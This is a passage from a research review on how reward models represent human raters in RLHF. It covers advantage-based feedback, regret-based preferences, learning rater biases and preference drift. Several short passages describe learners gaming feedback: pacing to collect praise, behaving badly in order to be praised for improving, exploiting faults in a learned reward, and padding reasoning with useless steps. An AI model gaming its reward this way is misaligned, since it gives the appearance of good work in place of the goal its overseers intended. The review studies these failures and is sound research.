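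The paper does not give the number of participants, and it tests only one step in one small task. The experimenters told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" and showed them examples of each, which encourages comparison with the dog's usual standard. The effect could be smaller when nobody draws attention to how the learner normally behaves.

### Feedback as advantage

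MacGlashan and colleagues interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total expected if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3.

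| Learner's usual behaviour | V | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the worst | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always the best | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Trainers praise the middle action when the learner is stuck on the worst one, and reprimand it once the learner has mastered the best. Their praise for the best action fades to zero as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. Fatigue would also explain that decline, but not the switch from praise to reprimand for the same action.

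The advantage account fits the "bad" group but not the "alright" group. A dog that takes the same detour for the third time is doing what it usually does, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The account also predicts the harshest feedback for the good dog, whose performance got worse, but the data show no sign of this. Perhaps people compared the step with the shortest route as well as with the dog's past behaviour, and were annoyed that the dog failed to improve.

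### COACH and TAMER

If feedback is an advantage, a learner can use it directly without first estimating a reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), does this in three steps:

1. The learner, in situation s, picks action a with probability π(a|s).
2. The trainer gives feedback f.
3. The algorithm changes the learner's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

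where α is a learning rate and ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback strengthens the action and negative feedback weakens it. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the fact that the learner tries some actions more often than others.

If f equals the advantage on average, the expected update points in the direction that increases total reward, and learning converges to a local optimum. The same holds if the trainer adds any amount that depends on the situation but not on the action, for example by rating every action lower by the same amount. In the expected update, this amount multiplies the sum of ∇π over all actions, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

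W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described an earlier method, TAMER, in 2009. It fits a function that predicts the trainer's feedback from the situation and the action, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It is a response-prediction model, and its inputs do not include what the learner usually does.

The difference appeared in trials with a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 with a games controller, and the software credited each signal to the action six steps earlier to allow for reaction time. COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer tried to teach, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder.

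MacGlashan and colleagues also set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearns correct behaviour. The trainer rewards the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then rewards it for moving forward when only the cylinder is there. When both objects are present, the robot correctly stays, but after the trainer rewards it once, it drives forward. With invented numbers, TAMER might predict a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving after the earlier rewards. A single +1 is much lower than 5, so TAMER lowers its estimate for staying, perhaps to 2, and moving now looks better. COACH treats the +1 as praise and makes staying more likely.

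The trainer in these trials was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used the feedback strategies that COACH was designed for. The trials therefore show that COACH works with a trainer who gives advantage-like feedback, but not that ordinary users would give such feedback.

A developer could fix TAMER's predictions by adding the learner's recent behaviour as an input. The model would then correctly predict +9.8 for the detour after bad runs and −18.3 after alright ones. But a policy trained to collect that predicted feedback could get praise by behaving badly and then improving, unless the punishment for behaving badly outweighed the praise. The learner can change what the trainer expects of it, which is part of the rater state that Carroll and colleagues describe. COACH avoids this problem because it doesn't plan to collect future feedback.

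### Praise as a signal rather than a payment

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines two hypotheses about how people use feedback such as treats and shocks. On the first, people use them as incentives and expect the learner to maximise its reward. On the second, people use them to signal which actions are correct and expect the learner to work out the intended behaviour.

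We can tell the two apart by checking whether teachers reward a learner for going in circles. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house. A dog that reads each biscuit as "yes, that way" will reach the house, but a dog that wants as many biscuits as possible will keep walking back and forth along the path. Ho and colleagues call a loop that returns to its starting point with a net gain a positive reward cycle. Someone setting incentives should avoid such loops, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them.

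In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps on a three-by-three grid, each taken by a different dog, on a slider from −1 (a shock) to 1 (treats). Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers counted a loop through the garden, where dogs were not supposed to go, only if the same person had separately judged that a dog would prefer that mixture of punishment and reward to nothing. One six-step loop through the garden earned a dog +1.20 on average. A repeat with 80 people found cycles in 36 of the 40 who used a scale of purely physical feedback, such as taps and rubs, and in 35 of the 40 who used a scale of purely verbal feedback.

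People reduced their rewards as a single dog improved. In one version, after the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, the six-step loop earned +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero, but correct steps on the way still earned about 0.4 each. This partly fits the advantage account, under which praise for a fully learned step should disappear.

In the third set of experiments, the dogs actually learned. Ho and colleagues assigned each of 180 people to train one of six algorithms over ten "days". Four of the algorithms maximised reward. The other two began with a probability for each possible target behaviour and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that a teacher rewards correct actions and punishes incorrect ones. Participants taught the whole route to the two algorithms that inferred a target. The four reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they paced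 along it collecting praise and did not reliably enter the house.

Participants had ample opportunity to notice this, but they did not reduce the rewards for steps along the way. They gave slightly larger rewards to the reward maximisers that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. The task could be taught in the time allowed, since a fixed pattern of incentives taught it to all six algorithms in simulation. The main result held in two more experiments with 180 people each, one in which the dogs never acted at random and one in which the learner was a cartoon child.

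A teacher who intended to set incentives but couldn't see why the dog was pacing would have failed in the same way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about what happens when a system treats praise as reward than about what people had in mind. People who receive feedback also seem to look for a message in it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*).

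The two successful algorithms are small goal-inference models, although they infer a target behaviour rather than a reward function. Their model of the human was crude, but it worked much better than adding up the feedback. One algorithm treated all 2,592 possible behaviours as equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 that would be best under some simple set of rewards for the tiles. People taught the first more successfully, so the second algorithm's extra assumptions did not help.

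The human model also did not describe everyone. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the model assumes. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. They seem to have been judging whether the dog was allowed to be there, although most of them had written that the goal was to reach the house.

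### Total reward or regret

The experiments so far used feedback on single actions, while RLHF mostly uses comparisons. For comparisons of clips, the usual human model is that people tend to prefer the clip with more total reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing in the task is random,

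regret = V\*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\* is the total reward that perfect behaviour would collect from a given point onwards. Take a task that costs 1 point per step until the learner reaches a goal, and two clips that both start five steps away, so that V\*(start) = −5.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | V\* at the end | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
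| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

A total-reward model predicts that half of people will pick each clip, because both clips lose 2 points. With the same logistic formula, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will pick the first clip.

Votes based on regret also distinguish good decisions from good luck. Suppose a safe option pays 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning W or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if W is 11 but not if W is 9. A person who always picks the clip with the higher reward will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss in both cases, so their votes don't show whether the gamble was wise. Someone who votes by regret prefers the gamble when W is 11, even if it loses, and the safe option when W is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited votes based on regret always identify the best policies, and that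 votes based on total reward sometimes don't. In the goal task, for example, adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty for each step into a bonus and makes it best never to reach the goal, but it doesn't change any prediction about clips of equal length.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

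On preferences not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. A model that always gave 54% probability to the choice the person made would have a loss of 0.62, and one that always gave 57% would have a loss of 0.57. The regret model is better, but neither predicts individual choices well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which the game was designed to make difficult.

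The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal deliveries more often than the total-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. Before these tests, the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the total-reward model, which had done worse than random behaviour without them.

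The advantage of a good human model may shrink in the same way when the aim is only to predict choices. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review experiments on how people choose between two gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists predicted choices better than standard machine learning did. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network did better than every existing psychological theory, although a model that mixed the classic theories matched it with far less data. A large reward model trained on many votes is therefore likely to predict them well without any theory of the rater. Only in the delivery game could the experimenters also test whether the inferred goal was right, because they had written the goal themselves.

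### From gridworlds to paid comparisons of text

Comparisons remove some of the dependence on the learner's past that MacGlashan and colleagues found. In the example with three actions, a trainer whose learner is stuck on the worst action rates the middle one +1 and the best one +2. Once the learner has mastered the best action, the trainer rates the middle one −1 and the best one 0. The best action is rated 1 higher both times, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 73% preference for it. Similarly, an annotator who has come to expect more from a chatbot will rate both replies lower but still prefer the same one.

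A rise in annotators' standards leaves their votes between two replies unchanged only if it lowers their opinion of both replies equally. If they start to care more about tone once every reply is accurate, their votes will change. Ratings on a scale and thumbs-up buttons are affected even by an equal drop, because each reply gets its own score.

Many paid annotators also judge isolated replies and know little about the system's usual behaviour. The first experiment by Ho and colleagues, where each step came from a different dog, is the closest match of these experiments. Even in that experiment, people split into groups that answered different questions, as Coyne expects when annotators get vague instructions. Their feedback on single steps also misled a learner that added it up. Developers who reward a language model for each step in a chain of reasoning may face the same problem, since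 a model could earn more by adding correct but useless steps.

Knox and colleagues note that the total-reward and regret models make identical predictions when both clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. For text, two final replies to the same prompt meet these conditions, so researchers cannot use votes between them to distinguish the models, however many they collect.

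They differ again when the conversation continues. Suppose that guessing what a user meant produces an answer worth 6, while asking a question is worth 0 in itself but leads to an answer worth 10. An annotator who judges only the reply prefers the guess, and one who looks ahead prefers the question. Knox, in *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, a talk on this work, argues that chatbot developers implicitly assume annotators look ahead. They train on each reply as if nothing followed it, which makes sense if the score already includes the value of what comes later. If annotators judge only the reply, the same training teaches a chatbot to guess rather than ask.

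None of the experiments above tested which kind of annotator is more common. The paper closest to this question is *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026). They argue that people judge a partial piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done, and they base a training method on this idea. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the larger of their two main models won 60.1% of comparisons, against 44.5% with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. A rival method based on people's aversion to losses reached 63.9%. The results suggest that their method is useful for training, but they aren't evidence of how human raters judge text, because the preference data were synthetic and the judges were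 GPT models.

Annotators' habits may also depend on how developers ask. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) build on this idea by studying whether developers can bring people's ratings closer to the human model that the algorithm already assumes. For the clarifying question, a developer might only need to tell annotators whether to count the later turns.

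Policy dependence would also be simple to test in text. Paid annotators could judge the same replies after reading either ten poor or ten excellent answers from the same chatbot. One group would rate each reply on a scale, and another would compare pairs of replies. If the advantage account is right, the ratings should depend on the quality of the earlier answers, but the pairwise choices should not.

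## Simulations and benchmarks that compare the two kinds of model

In a simulation, the experimenter specifies both the person's goal and their mistakes, and so can score a model on how well it predicts the simulated person's behaviour and on how much of the goal it recovers. Most of these studies use demonstrations instead of ratings, but the designer still chooses between predicting behaviour and inferring a goal that explains it.

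### Anticipating another driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues simulated a robot car on a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver follows just behind the robot. The robot does best if it merges left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't expect the human to slow down waits for them to pass and loses time.

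The robot plans its route by predicting how the human will react to it. The researchers compared two kinds of prediction:

- **Theory of mind.** The model assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as making progress, staying in lane and keeping away from other cars. It also assumes that the driver can see the robot's plan. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from recorded driving.
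- **Black box.** A neural network predicts the driver's moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, with no assumption about what the driver wants.

Both models were first trained on recordings of the human driving alone, and made very similar predictions afterwards, but only the robot with the theory-of-mind model merged in front. Its model already gave some weight to avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake. The network's training data had no examples of a driver reacting to anything, so it predicted that the robot's plan would have almost no effect on the driver.

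The theory-of-mind model improved with more data, but the network improved only with certain kinds of data. Recordings of the human near a car driving at constant speed didn't help it. Letting the network's robot drive and retraining on the results didn't help either, because that robot never attempted the merge, so the recordings never included a driver giving way. The network caught up only after the researchers added recordings of a robot that already followed the best route, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind model. A method that learned by trial and error, without predicting the driver, still performed far worse with several orders of magnitude more data.

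These tests gave the theory an advantage, because the simulated driver followed it exactly. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, a third stopped in panic when a car came up behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. With little data, the theory still did better than the network, even though it no longer described the driver correctly. With more data, the network usually matched the theory but did not do better.

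This was partly luck. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and with the aggressive driver the theory wrongly predicted that the human would slow down. The robot merged because of that error, which made it do worse over those few steps but better over the whole drive. A more accurate prediction would have made it drive worse. Swamy and colleagues expect the black box to do better in general if it has enough data of the right kind. In an earlier version of the task that they describe, the robot had to get a driver to move out of its lane, and almost any prediction, right or wrong, led to the right plan.

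The theory-of-mind model also predicted better than the network when the driver changed after training. Both models were trained on the original driver and then tested on altered ones. Several of the altered drivers drove more slowly, which made the merge easier, and the theory-of-mind model still predicted that the merge would succeed. The network predicted poorly because the situations did not resemble its training data.

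A reward model is in a similar position when the policy starts to produce outputs unlike any that raters compared. An assumption about what raters want may then generalise better than a record of their choices. But the experiment scored the robot on its own driving, not on whether it had found the driver's true weights, so a theory-of-mind model that inferred the wrong goal could still do well.

### Learning a person's biases

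A designer could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming a theory of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One simulated person planned perfectly. Two overweighted the near future, and only one of these foresaw being tempted by small rewards on the way. One looked only a short distance ahead, one was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one was not confident enough. Six more planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise added.

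The learned human model was a neural network that imitated planning. It took a map of walls and rewards and returned the probability of each action on each square. Shah and colleagues used it in two ways.

When the researchers knew some of a person's goals, they trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on 7,000 grids, giving it the rewards for each grid. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards on 1,000 other grids until its output matched the person's behaviour there.

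When the goals were unknown, they first trained the network to copy a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 grids. Starting from a perfect planner assumes that people are roughly rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann say any such method needs a normative assumption of this kind.

They scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and evaluating that plan under the true rewards. They also checked how often the inferred planner and rewards predicted the person's actions after the walls had moved. The table averages their results over the simulated people.

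| Method | Reward recovered, people without noise | Reward recovered, noisy people | Actions predicted on new layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network that learns the biases, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network that learns the biases, no goals known | 87% | 86% | 61% |
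| The same, without the rational starting point | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 24% |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming either standard model, mainly because each standard model fails for some people. But the gain was smaller than this suggests. For people without noise, an exact planner that assumed near-perfect planning recovered 96%, even though five of the six were biased. Replacing the exact planner with a network lowered that by about 9 points, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. The exact planner failed when people were noisy, so a developer would have to know beforehand whether to expect noise.

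The method that predicted actions best, with 69% accuracy, recovered almost none of the reward, so a developer who chose a model by how well it predicted behaviour would have chosen the worst one for recovering the reward. Its planner and rewards did not have to make sense separately, and although together they reproduced the behaviour, the rewards were meaningless to any other planner. The exact planner predicted only 24% of actions, close to the 20% expected from guessing among the five actions, yet it recovered the most reward when people acted without noise. Several actions were often equally good, so a model with the right goal could easily choose a different one from the person.

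### Estimating how reliable each kind of answer is

A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann rule and estimates only β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the better option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway along its path. Earlier work had usually set β to 1 or another constant for every kind of feedback.

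One study gave a simulated person four known reward functions, collected five answers for each, and chose the β that made those answers most probable. It then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five new answers. When the person made many random errors, the fitted β led to much better inferences than β = 1, and to nearly the same inferences as the true β.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a developer considers only two possibilities, that reply A is worth 1 more than reply B, or 1 less. A is really better, but the rater slips and picks B. The Boltzmann rule then multiplies the odds of the wrong possibility by exp(β). With β = 1 that factor is 2.7, so the developer still has doubts. With β = 5 it is 148, and the developer is almost certain of the wrong ranking. If the rater never slips, a developer who assumes a low β still favours the right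 ranking, but with less certainty.

This concern is smaller in ordinary RLHF, because a network trained only on comparisons can account for β by rescaling all its scores. It matters more when a developer pools data from careful and careless annotators, or combines comparisons with other kinds of feedback, because no single scale fits all the data.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether fitting β could replace modelling a systematic bias. Fitting β helped with simulated people who undervalued the future and with those who judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment, although a method given the exact bias often did much better. It made no difference for people who overrated the chance of good outcomes. In some of these cases, the Boltzmann rule could not reproduce the behaviour well with any reward function. For extremely short-sighted people, the rule fitted the behaviour closely,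 but it did so equally well with almost every candidate reward function, so the goal could not be identified.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a system should request. Jeon and colleagues' rug example suggests that demonstrations reveal more than comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that this is true for reliable people, but that comparisons reveal more when people are unreliable. Many of the paths a person could take reveal little about the goal, and an erratic person often takes one of them. In a comparison, the system can choose both options so that either answer is informative.

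Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with real people, in which seven users gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations and was no worse for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped a great deal when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a small sample, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of calibration requires assigning people a known goal. An annotation project could calibrate in a similar way by including pairs of replies that its designers have already ranked.

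### Learning the way from behaviour to goal

Ghosal and colleagues use known goals to fit one number, and Shah and colleagues use them to fit a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use them to skip the human model and learn directly which goals go with which behaviour. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect many tasks. For each one, record some of a person's behaviour and, separately, the true reward in a sample of situations.
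2. Feed the behaviour into a network that condenses it into a list of numbers describing the task.
3. Feed that list and one situation into a second network, which predicts the reward there.
4. Adjust both networks to minimise the squared difference between predicted and true rewards.
5. For a new task, supply only the behaviour. The networks then score any situation, and a policy trains on those scores.

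This method combines the two approaches. It uses ordinary supervised training, as a response-prediction model does, but the input is the person's behaviour and the label is their goal. Nobody has to specify the errors people make. Someone who always reaches 10 centimetres to the left of the target is as informative as someone who reaches straight for it, as long as people in the training examples did the same.

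Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the predicted reward converges to the average of all the reward functions that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. A policy that is optimal for this average earns the highest expected total reward given that behaviour, because the expected total over several possible reward functions equals the total under their average. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best possible network, that the network family contains the right answer, and that the sampled situations cover everything the policy might meet. The new behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training examples, which may not hold if people's habits or preferences shift.

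The earlier example about long answers shows a limit of the guarantee. A rater picks the longer answer 73% of the time. Suppose that among people with known goals who vote this way, half value length at 1 and half at 0.2. The method would give length a value of 0.6. A factual error lowers the score by 0.7, so the method would score a long answer with an error 0.1 below a short correct answer, while a Bradley-Terry model would score it 0.3 above. The method's ranking is wrong for the raters who value length at 1, because it can only use the two groups' proportions in the examples.

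The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or pick up an object and place it there. Schwarzer and colleagues trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recorded behaviours and 10,000 labelled situations. In one test, the recordings showed the arm gesturing towards the target but never picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means being at the target throughout. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. The imitation methods had no access to the other tasks with known rewards, so the comparison mainly shows that they do badly when people don't demonstrate the task itself.

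In a harder test the arm circled the mirror image of the target. The table gives the scores for different amounts of training data.

| Training data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labels each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Policy trained on the true rewards | 0.96 | 0.90 |

When the policy explored situations that the labelled data did not cover, it sometimes exploited faults in the learned reward. Random noise in the behaviour also lowered the scores, because it destroys information that no method can recover.

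Schwarzer and colleagues then ran a version of their method on Shah and colleagues' grids, with 5,000 examples for training and 2,000 for checking. For all 12 kinds of simulated person, it recovered nearly all the available reward and matched or beat the network that learns biases from known goals. They conjecture that the earlier method loses accuracy both when it learns an approximate planner and when it works backwards through that planner.

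Here a simulator supplied the true rewards, which are hard to find for real raters because their goals come with no such label. The exception is when designers only want annotators to extend the designers' own judgement, as in the first of Coyne's roles. Those designers could judge a sample of replies themselves and train a model to predict their judgement from the annotators' votes. For anything the designers would also misjudge, such as a well-hidden error in a long report, these examples would teach the model the wrong goal.

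### Features, reasons and written criteria

Standard preference datasets for language models don't record what the raters wanted, so researchers usually score a reward model by how often it matches votes left out of its training data.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models in this way on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset about helpful and harmless replies. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of chosen from rejected replies. They then gave the models four extra numbers for each reply: its length, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, reached 0.84.

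The larger number means better prediction, but the extra inputs give no reason to think the model is closer to what raters want. If raters are biased towards long replies, including length as an input helps the model reproduce that bias. The design does make the weight on length easier to see, and a developer could set it to zero, but the part of the model that processes the text can still detect length.

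Raters can also give reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of clips of a robot driving to a goal off-road. People picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model outputs a score, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a prediction of the ticked reasons. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the clip, so learning to predict the reasons influences the score.

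The dataset had 350 comparisons, with a tenth held back for checking, so a single vote in that tenth changes the measured accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. Adding the learned reward to the robot's task reward raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. This comparison measures the effect of all the human feedback, including the votes, not of the reasons alone.

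In this design a reason is one more answer for the model to predict, but it could also serve as evidence of what the rater wants. If someone ticks "safe clearance" and the simulator recorded that the robot nearly hit a rock, the rater probably wants clearance and misjudged the clip. Lang and Forré's belief models would use the mismatch to infer this. Under Nayak and colleagues' training loss, the model instead learns to predict "safe clearance" for that clip, and the vote still raises the clip's score.

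Another way to make raters' standards explicit is to write them as text. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024, asks a language model to write principles that would explain a set of votes. It groups similar principles and keeps those that best allow a language model to reproduce the votes. The result looks like the kind of standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to learn, and people can read it and argue about it. But because the method selects principles that reproduce the votes, it would keep "Choose the longer reply" if that predicted them, whether raters valued length or mistook it for effort. The method infers raters' goals only when someone reads the list and removes the principles that describe mistakes.

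Some reward models write out criteria or a chain of reasoning before they score a reply. This may help them notice a factual error that a quick rater missed. But if developers then train them to match the rater's vote, they are penalised for acting on what they noticed. They could also learn to give respectable-sounding reasons for verdicts that follow the raters' habits. Whether a model predicts raters' responses or infers their goals depends on what its training treats as correct when the reasoning and the vote disagree, so developers can't tell from the written reasoning alone.

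### What agreement with votes can't detect

A model's agreement with raters is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters agree with each other. If 73% of raters prefer reply A, even a perfect model of those raters will match a randomly chosen one only 73% of the time. An accuracy of 70% would be excellent on such pairs but poor on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Neither the raters' agreement with each other nor the model's agreement with them shows whether the majority was right.

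A model can also misrank replies even when most raters prefer the better one in every pair. Xing gives an example with three replies, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice the difference between B and C but pay less attention to the differences between A and B and between A and C. The table uses numbers consistent with this example and shows the single set of scores that best fits the votes, which is 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

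| Pair | Share that picks the truly better reply | Share that the fitted scores predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 88% | 75% |

B ends up above A because it beat C so clearly, even though the raters never preferred B to A. More votes on the same three pairs would not change the result.

This kind of distortion can be detectable in the votes. If one score per reply explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop, from A to B to C and back to A, would add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing tested for such loops using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The evidence is weaker if ties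 count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing also notes that pooling votes over different prompts and people could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote when predicting votes, where a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts votes in this dataset nearly as well as any model could. However, the test detects only errors that are inconsistent with each other. Xing shows that if every rater gives the same bonus to a familiar format, a set of scores that includes the bonus fits the votes exactly. Such a bias creates no loops, and scores that include it agree better with held-out votes.

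Information other than the votes can help distinguish a close comparison from one in which raters missed the difference. Xing used an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice was good evidence of which bar was closer, but almost no evidence of how much closer. Response times gave some evidence of that, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A developer could also record response times for ratings of text, although a slow vote might reflect a close pair or just a long reply, and a quick one might come from a rater who missed the difference.

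## Feedback from raters whose preferences drift

Developers collect comparisons over months or years, but the Bradley-Terry formula does not account for when a rater made each one. Meanwhile, raters may learn new facts, change their tastes or get tired. Preference drift is any change in their judgements that the system being trained did not cause. The policy cannot exploit drift, unlike the influence that Carroll and colleagues study, but drift can leave a reward model with comparisons that no longer match the raters' judgements.

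### One score for several rater states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state s, which covers mood, attention and self-control:

P_s(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A | s) − r(B | s))))

Here r(A | s) is the score that a rater in state s gives to output A. Preference datasets rarely record s, so the reward model learns from an average over states, each weighted by its share of the labels:

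average P = sum over states of (share of labels from s) × P_s

Suppose that 80% of the labels come from rested raters, who prefer A to B 70% of the time, and 20% from tired raters, who prefer A 20% of the time. Then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of the labels favour A. A reward model fitted to all the labels scores A 0.41 higher than B, whereas one fitted only to the rested raters' labels would score it 0.85 higher. The 0.41 difference describes neither group, since rested raters prefer A more strongly and tired raters prefer B.

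Averaging can also produce votes that no single set of scores fits. Suppose half the votes come from attentive raters who score three replies at 4, 2 and 0, and half from raters so tired that they choose at random. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for the best reply over the middle one and 0.80 for the middle one over the worst. If a single set of scores fit these votes, the log-odds for the best over the worst would be 1.60, but they are only 1.05. Xing's test for loops could detect this inconsistency but could not identify its cause.

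### When shifts cancel and when they survive

If raters' states vary independently and their votes scatter evenly around a stable preference, the variation acts like random label noise, and collecting more votes reduces its effect.

However, this variation averages out only if it raises and lowers the rater's choice probabilities by equal amounts. Suppose the true difference between a rater's scores for two outputs is 2, and moods move it to 3 or 1 equally often. The rater then prefers the better output 95% or 73% of the time, which averages to 84%. The model therefore fits a difference of 1.67, which ranks the outputs correctly but understates the gap.

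A shift that keeps pushing votes the same way survives averaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the average as

average P = P₀ + f × δ

where P₀ is the preference without the shift, f is the share of labels that raters gave in the shifted state, and δ is the change in probability that the state causes. In the example with tired raters, f is 0.2 and δ is −0.5, so the average falls by 10 percentage points however many votes the developer collects.

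This happens even if the raters are independent of each other. Correlation between them doesn't change the average shift, but it makes any estimate less precise. If N raters work in groups of n, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

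Training can amplify a small shift in raters' preferences. If strain moves a preference from 50% to 53%, the score difference rises by 0.12. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of producing the favoured reply over the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

### A hypothesis about strained raters

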